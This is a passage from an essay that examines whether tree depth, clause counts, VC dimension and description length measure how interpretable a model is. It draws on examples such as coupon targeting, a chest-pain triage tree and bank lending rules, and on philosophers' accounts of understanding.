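Some of these reasons have little to do with readers. The number of species determines how many leaves the bird tree needs, whether or not a reader can take them all in. The limit of three branches is meant to help readers, but in the animal survey the branching factor had little connection with people's ratings.

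Computing time has also kept trees shallow. According to van der Linden and colleagues, Bertsimas and Dunn had to limit most of their influential 2017 study of optimal trees to data sets of 100 cases or trees of depth 2, because their method could not handle larger problems. Newer programs can handle hundreds of thousands of cases, but their running time still grows exponentially with the maximum size of the tree.

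Agreement between papers is weak evidence that a depth limit suits readers. If ten groups all stop at depth 4, they may have copied one another or faced the same computing limits. Their agreement would be stronger evidence if each group had tested several depths on readers and found that readers did worse with trees deeper than 4.

### Clauses for the customer, VC dimension for the sample

Zhang (2025), in *Optimal Comprehensible Targeting*, studies how much profit a shop loses if it must be able to explain to customers how it decides who gets a discount. The explanation must state the whole policy in a sentence, such as "target a customer if she lives in Chicago and has not bought in the last thirty days". A policy joins clauses with "and", "or" or "exactly one of", and any clause may be negated. Zhang mainly considers policies of at most five clauses, so that a sales representative can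 state them in conversation.

A sentence with a given number of clauses can be written as a tree of the same depth. We start with a test for the first clause and add the others one at a time. For "and", we put the new test at every yes-leaf, for "or" at every no-leaf, and for "exactly one of" at every leaf. Each clause adds at most one level. A tree can't always be written as a sentence with as many clauses as the tree has levels, because a tree of depth 2 can have a different second test on each branch. That makes three tests, while a two-clause sentence has only two.

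Zhang uses the VC dimension to limit the profit a shop can expect to lose by choosing a policy from a sample of n customers. Suppose the shop has 50 variables and can make three clauses from each, or 300 clauses including negations. Zhang counts 3² × 300³, or 243 million, possible sentences with three clauses. The VC dimension of this class is at most the base-2 logarithm of that number, rounded down, which is 27. With five clauses, it is at most 47. Because the dimension is finite, Zhang can apply an existing theorem to show that the expected loss of profit, compared with the best policy in the class, is at most a constant times √(VC dimension/n). If we use 27 and 47 as the dimensions, going from three clauses to five raises this limit by about a third. Having four times as many customers halves it.

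Researchers usually use the number of clauses or the depth of the tree to represent the listener's effort in understanding an explanation, and the VC dimension to limit the error that comes from having only a sample. The two concerns can lead to different limits. Zhang tried policies of up to ten clauses on data from 176,961 households, half of which had received a coupon for $10 off. On customers held back for testing, profits fell only after eight clauses, and then only slightly. The limit of five clauses therefore serves to keep the policy easy to explain in conversation, since a longer policy would still have avoided overfitting.

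The best three-clause policy that Zhang's search found earned an expected $2.80 per customer, compared with $3.03 for a neural network and $2.42 for sending everyone the coupon. Zhang calls the 23-cent difference between the first two the cost of explanation. This estimate is uncertain, because the standard errors of the two figures are $0.27 and $0.24. When Zhang instead chose the three-clause policy that best imitated the network, it earned only $2.59. The comparison is slightly biased towards the direct search, which could use all the training data at once, while the imitation had to split them between two steps. Still, replacing a black box with a small tree that approximates it is risky, because the tree can reproduce the black box's mistakes.

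The winning policy also shows that a count of clauses can miss ambiguity. The policy selects customers who bought many items at Christmas and did not spend much in spring or spent little during last year's holiday promotion. Zhang means that either the first two conditions must hold or the third must. But a customer could also read the sentence as requiring many purchases at Christmas and one of the other two conditions. Someone who bought little at Christmas and little during the promotion gets the coupon under the first reading but not under the second. A tree would remove the ambiguity, although its depth would equal the number of clauses in the sentence.

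Zhang also suggests using the VC dimension as an interpretability score. In an overview of the method, Zhang writes comprehension as "1/(Model Complexity)" and suggests that the VC dimension or Rademacher complexity could make this rigorous. Zhang's results give each policy's number of clauses and profit, but no VC scores. Such a score could not help the shop choose between two three-clause sentences, because they belong to the same class.

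It would also miss a problem that Zhang solves by judgement. A data scientist could use a black box to estimate how much the coupon would affect each customer's spending, and then write the policy "target a customer if her estimate is high enough". This policy has only one clause, and its tree has depth 1, but Zhang rejects it because nobody can see where the estimate comes from. The policy is a practical version of using a neural network as its own base class. To avoid this problem, Zhang assumes from the start that managers, customers and regulators understand every column of the data.

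### The limit of five to nine conditions

Zhang takes the limit of five clauses from computer scientist Tim Miller's 2019 review of research on explanation. Nemecek and colleagues instead give a range, and credit Feldman with finding that people can understand logical rules with a Boolean complexity of up to five to nine, depending on their ability. The same range appears in the title of psychologist George Miller's 1956 paper, *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two*, but that paper is about memory and perception.

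Feldman found that accuracy fell as Boolean complexity rose, but someone must decide how much accuracy is enough before this can be used to set a limit. Nine is not an absolute maximum, since some people learn Shepard's type VI, which has a complexity of 10. In *The logic of human learning*, a commentary published with Feldman's paper, Chater (2000) called the result important but pointed out that Boolean concepts are a "restricted domain", and asked how far it would generalize to other kinds of concept. Feldman's participants also had to work out each concept from pictures, whereas the reader of a tree can see the rule.

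Nemecek and colleagues apply the range to the rule at each leaf. In a tree of depth 4, each rule has at most four conditions, which is below the range. But the whole tree's concept can still exceed the range, as type VI does with a tree of depth 3. The depth limit is therefore more useful to someone who wants the reason for one decision than to someone who has to understand the whole policy.

George Miller's number comes from different tasks. People can repeat about seven digits or words after hearing them once. In separate experiments, they could reliably tell apart about seven levels of a single quality, such as the pitch of a tone. Miller suspected that the two numbers were similar by coincidence. He stressed that memory holds "chunks", which can contain more for someone who knows the material. The psychologist Nelson Cowan argued in 2001 that the limit is closer to four chunks when people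 can't rehearse the items or combine them into larger groups.

These results matter most for a rule that someone has to remember, such as a discount policy that a sales representative explains without notes. By Cowan's estimate, even five unfamiliar clauses may be too many for her. A clerk with a printed tree only has to remember her place in it, so neither number limits how deep the tree can be. What counts as one chunk also depends on the person. "Household income above 100,000" may be one chunk for a bank clerk and several for a new customer.

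### A three-question tree for chest pain

Doctors have used a very shallow tree to decide which patients with chest pain belong in a coronary care unit. The physicians Lee Green and David Mehr described the background in *What Alters Physicians' Decisions to Admit to the Coronary Care Unit?* (1997). Doctors at a Michigan hospital were sending about 90% of patients with suspected heart trouble to the unit, including many who did not need it. Researchers gave them a chart for converting clinical signs into a probability of acute heart disease. Their decisions improved, and stayed better even after the researchers took the chart away. The doctors seemed to have learned which signs mattered and could do without the exact probabilities.

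Green and Mehr therefore designed a tree with three questions:

1. Does the electrocardiogram show a particular change, in what doctors call the ST segment? If so, the patient goes to the coronary care unit.
2. If not, is chest pain the main complaint? If it isn't, the patient goes to an ordinary bed.
3. If it is, does the patient have any of five other signs, such as an earlier heart attack? If so, the patient goes to the coronary care unit, and otherwise to an ordinary bed.

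Psychologists call this a fast-and-frugal tree, because each question leads to an immediate decision for some patients. It has depth 3 and four leaves. On the hospital's records, it would have sent more of the patients who were having a heart attack to the unit than the doctors did, and fewer of those who weren't. It also did at least as well as the chart. But the comparison used few patients, all from one hospital, so the tree might do worse elsewhere.

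The tree has depth 3 only if we treat the third question as a single test. If we ask about the five signs separately, the tree has depth 7 and eight leaves. A doctor who has just read the patient's history and electrocardiogram may answer the combined question at a glance. A patient who wants to check the decision has to understand each sign, so the deeper tree better describes her work.

The best evidence from actual use concerns the chart, since the doctors kept their improved habits without it. Supporters of simple heuristics have reported that the hospital's doctors liked the tree and kept using it. If so, a shallow tree can be practical in an emergency, though not necessarily because it is shallow. The tree may also be practical because it uses terms every doctor knows and leads to only two possible actions. To test whether depth matters, researchers could give doctors a deeper tree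 with the same signs and actions, and compare how quickly and accurately they use the two.

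## What philosophers and critics say the measures leave out

The chest pain tree is short, but it helps only readers who know what an ST segment is and why a change in it matters. Philosophers and critics of interpretability research argue that numbers such as depth leave out this knowledge and much else that understanding requires. One philosophical theory connects understanding with brevity, though it uses a different measure.

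### Understanding as compression

Wilkenfeld (2019) argues in *Understanding as Compression* that people understand something when they can generate a lot of useful information about it from a compact mental representation. In a given context, one person understands a subject better than another to the extent that she can produce more of the information that matters there from a shorter accurate description. She also needs some idea of which information matters.

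As a graduate student, Wilkenfeld knew someone who prepared for a logic exam by memorizing an entire proof. If he had forgotten even a trivial step in the middle, he would have been lost. An experienced logician remembers the plan of the proof and the rules of the system and can work out the rest. A clerk who has memorized the verdicts for all 32 combinations of five documents is in the same position as the student, but one who knows the rule "an odd number are there" can produce all 32 from that short sentence and can continue if the bank adds a sixth document.

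Wilkenfeld measures compression with the minimum description length principle from statistics, which adds the length of a hypothesis to the length of whatever else we need to recover the data exactly. Suppose we have 1,000 applicants' answers to 20 yes/no questions and want to record the bank's verdicts. A plain list takes 1,000 yes/no entries, while a tree of depth 3 takes at most 39. If the tree gets 20 verdicts wrong, we need about 10 more entries to record the number of mistakes and 138 to identify them, for a total of 187. A tree of depth 5 takes up to 166 entries. If it makes 5 mistakes, the total is 219, so the shallower tree gives the shorter description. If it makes none, the total is 176 and the deeper tree is better.

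Description length is closer to this account than VC dimension or depth. It applies to a single rule, which VC dimension does not. Unlike depth, it covers the whole rule and falls whenever a pattern such as "an odd number" makes the rule shorter to state. Feldman's Boolean complexity is one kind of description length.

The length of a description also depends on the language it is written in. Wilkenfeld thinks the choice of language doesn't matter much if the language is expressive enough and the data are rich enough. This is a good reply for large bodies of data, because translating between two such languages adds at most a fixed length. But that fixed length may exceed the length of the description of a tree with three tests.

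Wilkenfeld's definition of understanding requires a description that a person could use. Logicians can build "and", "or" and "not" from a single connective called the Sheffer stroke, which means "not both". If we write it as a vertical line, "A or B" becomes "(A | A) | (B | B)". The philosopher Paul Humphreys pointed out that such systems are more unified than ordinary logic but harder to understand. Wilkenfeld replies that most people could only memorize them by rote, so they would not have compressed anything.

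The same requirement rules out the one-question tree that runs a neural network to get its answer, because Wilkenfeld thinks someone understands little if they only know which button starts a program that makes the predictions.

However, if the relevant description is the shortest one a particular person can use, nobody can compute it from the model alone. Wilkenfeld suggests that we could in principle compare people's understanding by degree of compression, but he calls this advantage speculative and acknowledges that he relied mostly on his own intuitions about cases. The theory therefore gives a reason to look for short descriptions but doesn't validate any existing count as a proxy.

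### What the features mean

In a 2014 position paper, the computer scientist Alex Freitas argued against using model size as the only measure of comprehensibility. The number of nodes in a model does not reflect what those nodes represent.

Lipton points out that keeping a model's form simple can make its features harder to explain. Deep networks usually work on raw or lightly processed data, while a linear model often needs hand-engineered features to be as accurate. Such features can also reduce a tree's depth while making its inputs harder to explain. This is partly why he denies that any family of models is interpretable regardless of the model's size and inputs.

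Suppose a bank has two trees that give every applicant the same verdict. The first asks up to four familiar questions:

1. Is the monthly repayment more than a third of the applicant's income? If so, refuse.
2. If not, has she missed a payment in the past year? If she hasn't, approve.
3. If she has, is the bank's debt adviser helping her? If not, refuse.
4. If so, has she now paid what she owed? If she has, approve, and otherwise refuse.

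This tree has depth 4 and five leaves. The second tree approves an applicant if the coded features v₁ and v₂ are both "yes", and otherwise refuses her. The bank's computer sets v₁ to "yes" if she passes the first question, and v₂ to "yes" if her answers to the other three would lead to approval. The second tree has depth 2 and three leaves, so it scores better on both counts.

A clerk who has the coded tree and can see both values on her screen can predict the verdict at least as quickly as a colleague with the familiar tree. But if a customer with no missed payments asks what would happen should she miss one next month, the colleague can tell her that the bank would refuse her unless she got help from the adviser and caught up. The clerk can't, because she doesn't know that v₂ has anything to do with payments.

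She also can't justify a refusal in a way that helps the customer. Lipton argues that for people to contest algorithmic decisions, explanations must make claims that could be false and give people a way to dispute them. The customer could use a bank statement to disprove "You missed a payment in March and the adviser isn't helping you", but has no way to check "Your v₂ was no", which may be true.

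If the bank recorded the missed payment by mistake, the colleague can find the wrong entry, correct it and work out the new verdict. The clerk with the coded tree sees only that v₂ is "no", so she can't do this. She also can't question whether the rule should ask about the adviser, because she doesn't know that it does.

The bank could solve these problems by giving her the definitions of v₁ and v₂. Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, would call this an interpretation, which they define as something people do to an explanation to make it more understandable. In one of their examples, an explanation of how a neural network classifies breast tissue contains a variable v, and someone replaces v throughout with "radiologically white tissue". Such a replacement doesn't change the depth of a tree, however much it helps the reader. Description length works better for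 the bank's trees if we count the definitions. The coded tree and its definitions together contain the same four questions as the familiar tree, so the coded version is no shorter.

A defender of depth could reply that the bank should agree on its vocabulary first and compare depths afterwards. In *ML interpretability*, Räz (2024) also defends a narrower question against Lipton. He argues that engineered features affect how a model relates to the world, but that we still need to know what it takes to grasp the function the model computes. In that narrow sense, the clerk with the coded tree has grasped how v₁ and v₂ determine the verdict. Her customers would still want to know what v₁ and v₂ are, and people in the animal survey preferred trees with meaningful names. Depth is a fairer measure once the vocabulary is settled, but the bank then needs some other way to choose that vocabulary.

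### What the reader already knows

An explanation may use words that some readers don't know. Erasmus and colleagues point out that the engineer who built a medical system may understand an explanation of it that a radiologist can't follow. They conclude that researchers should distinguish explanation from understanding.

Erasmus and colleagues start with a classic theory in which explaining an event means deducing it from laws and observations. If we replace one law with several that jointly imply it, the deduction becomes harder to follow but remains valid, so it is still an explanation. Similarly, they argue, we can explain a neural network's output by listing the network's weights, structure and input, and the rule that it chooses the most probable class. They make the same case for three other theories of explanation. They conclude that complexity never makes a network less explainable,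 only harder to understand, and that understanding depends partly on the person.

On this view, a path with 400 tests explains a verdict just as much as a path with two. Other philosophers object that an explanation has to suit its audience. Erasmus and colleagues reply that people can explain things they don't yet understand, as students often do while they learn. This dispute over the word "explanation" matters little for choosing a measure, because both sides can accept that most readers would not understand the path with 400 tests and some would not understand the path with two.

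Räz thinks that understanding can depend on the person without being too subjective to measure, because people should be able to teach and learn how to grasp a model, and to verify whether someone else grasps it. He takes several tests from earlier philosophers, which check whether a person can reason about the model, say what would happen if an input changed, or anticipate its general behaviour without calculating. An examiner could give these tests to clerks and customers separately.

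Depth may still work as a proxy within a group of people who know similar things. If a bank trains all its clerks in the same terms and tests them on trees of several depths, it can use the results to set a depth limit for those clerks. It would need new tests before giving the same trees to customers.

### What the reader wants to do

Lipton found that researchers want interpretable models for very different reasons, including trust, fairness and the discovery of causes. Some of these reasons don't require anyone to read the model. For example, if trust just means confidence that a model performs well, evidence of its accuracy is enough.

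Grote, in *The Allure of Simplicity*, applies this kind of reasoning to medicine. He argues that opacity is a problem insofar as it could interfere with ensuring that a model generalizes or with helping clinicians and machines make good decisions together. A hospital that wants to know whether a model works on its own patients can start by testing it on their records, since even a short tree could fail on them.

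According to Räz, the philosopher Maya Krishnan argues that the word "interpretability" lacks a clear meaning and questions whether interpretability is an important problem in its own right. Erasmus and colleagues report her argument that the search for a definition is misguided because it limits the possible solutions to making models more transparent. Suppose a regulator wants to know whether a bank's decision tree refuses women more often than men with the same finances. Whatever the tree's depth, the regulator can check by submitting pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's sex and comparing the decisions.

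Erasmus and colleagues find the point about other solutions compelling, but don't think it is a reason to stop defining interpretability, especially when researchers keep confusing it with explainability. Some purposes also require people to know how the model behaves. Räz argues that people who want to challenge predictions that affect them first have to know what those predictions are. He adds that we can't understand why a model behaves as it does without some understanding of what it does. Krishnan's argument therefore works well against demanding a shallow tree for every purpose, but less well against wanting one where customers may appeal.

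### Why a rule holds

A reader can know exactly what a tree does without knowing why its rule fits the data. Lipton discusses a 2015 paper by Rich Caruana and co-authors on a model that predicted the risk of dying from pneumonia. The model predicted a lower risk for patients who also had asthma. This matched the data, because hospitals had treated those patients more aggressively. But if doctors had used the model to decide whom to treat first, patients with asthma would have received less care, and the prediction would no longer have been valid.

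"Does the patient have asthma?" is a short question that everyone understands, so a reader wouldn't suspect a problem from the tree's depth or its terms. The bank's question about the debt adviser could mislead people in the same way. Customers who get help may repay their loans because the adviser keeps helping them. If the bank took its approvals as proof that they no longer needed help and withdrew the adviser, more of them might default.

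Compression alone doesn't prevent this mistake, because the asthma rule is a good summary of the hospitals' records. Wilkenfeld deliberately leaves causes out of his definition of understanding, because mathematicians understand proofs, which have no causes, and because he thinks that in some contexts we understand the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand mainly through its role in starting the First World War. But he lets the context determine what kind of information counts. A doctor choosing a treatment needs to know what would happen to patients with asthma if they received less care, and she can't work that out from the rule. We can use his definition to explain what she is missing, but only because it takes her situation into account, unlike a count of tests or symbols.

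Räz distinguishes understanding a model from understanding something in the world with it. Depth and VC dimension can be proxies only for understanding the model. He reports that the philosopher Emily Sullivan thinks we already understand machine learning models well enough to use them to understand the systems they model. He and Claus Beisbart have challenged this claim. If Sullivan is right, scientists might learn about a disease from a network whose calculations they can't follow, so a low complexity score would not be necessary for understanding the disease. Whether or not she is right, the asthma rule shows that a low score is not sufficient for that understanding.

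Supporters of depth rarely claim that it provides causal knowledge, so it would be unfair to fault it for not doing so. A small, readable model can still lead a reader to ask the right question. A doctor who sees "asthma" next to "low risk" has a reason to ask why, as the physician who examined the diabetes tree did. In a tree with 1,000 leaves, the doctor might never reach the line about asthma.

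### Following every path and grasping the whole

Linear models and trees have to be read differently. If a linear model adds two points to an applicant's score for each year in her job, it does so for every applicant, so a reader only has to learn the effect once. Räz points out that a reader can't infer how a tree behaves in one region from how it behaves in another. The reader has to look first at how the whole tree divides the cases, and then at the verdict in each region.

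Erasmus and colleagues show how a local explanation relates to a more general one, using the example of a network that has learned to output a number's absolute value. The explanation that the output equals the input is simpler than the full rule and true for positive inputs, but false for −1. We could add a second explanation for negative inputs, that the network reverses the sign. Someone might then use both explanations correctly without noticing that the output is always the number's distance from zero.

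A clerk could similarly follow all five paths of the bank's tree without seeing the policy behind them. The bank lends to people who can afford the repayments, and it overlooks a missed payment if they have accepted help and caught up. Someone who knows this policy can reconstruct most of the tree and recognize when a proposed change conflicts with it.

The *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* describes the desire to grasp "how things hang together" as a lasting part of human life. *Compressing Graphs* tries to combine this idea with Wilkenfeld's by proposing that the content of understanding has the form of a graph that people can compress. Kästner and Crook make a related complaint in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*. They argue that the divide-and-conquer strategy of research on opaque AI systems fails to provide the knowledge of how a trained system works as a whole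 that goals such as safety require.

The objection is weaker for very small trees. Someone who has followed all three paths of the papaya tree has little left to learn about it, but the more leaves a tree has, the more she has to connect.

### Small size as one constraint among several

Many of these criticisms apply to defining interpretability as size, which the more careful defenders of size measures don't do. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin regards interpretability as domain-specific and sparsity (using few features or terms) as one useful constraint among several. On this view, a bank should choose features and model forms that suit lending, and a hospital may need different ones.

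In *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions* (2019), Rudin also calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. The bank may therefore be able to use a small model without losing accuracy, but it still has to look for one, and such a model may not exist for every problem.

Räz provides some support for limiting size, and even for the VC dimension. He argues that only small trees are highly interpretable, because a tree of unlimited size can fit any finite set of data and so imitate functions that nobody could grasp. Trees of unlimited size have infinite VC dimension for the same reason. Räz also thinks that models become less interpretable as the number of inputs grows, but that a small tree can remain easy to grasp because the reader can ignore every input it doesn't test. The VC dimension follows a similar pattern. If the number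 of yes/no inputs rises from 20 to 1,000, the VC dimension of linear rules rises from 21 to 1,001, while the upper bound for trees of depth 3 rises only from 38 to 77.

This agreement makes the VC dimension a plausible rough guide to the interpretability of families of models, though not of particular trees. Räz prefers to say that a tree becomes gradually less interpretable as it grows, which avoids the need for an exact cutoff for what counts as a small tree.

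Freitas's paper discusses another constraint that can make models easier to comprehend and accept: monotonicity, which requires a verdict to move in only one direction as a feature increases. Suppose a bank's tree approves people who earn between 30,000 and 40,000 or at least 45,000, and refuses everyone else. It needs only depth 2, because it can test whether income is below 40,000 and then compare it with either 30,000 or 45,000. A clerk would struggle to defend this tree to someone who earns 42,000. She could more easily defend a tree of depth 3 that requires an income of at least 30,000, a job and no unpaid debts. The first tree is shallower, but a monotonicity constraint on income rules it out. The bank could impose that constraint, restrict the tests to questions its customers understand, and then look for the smallest accurate tree that remains.
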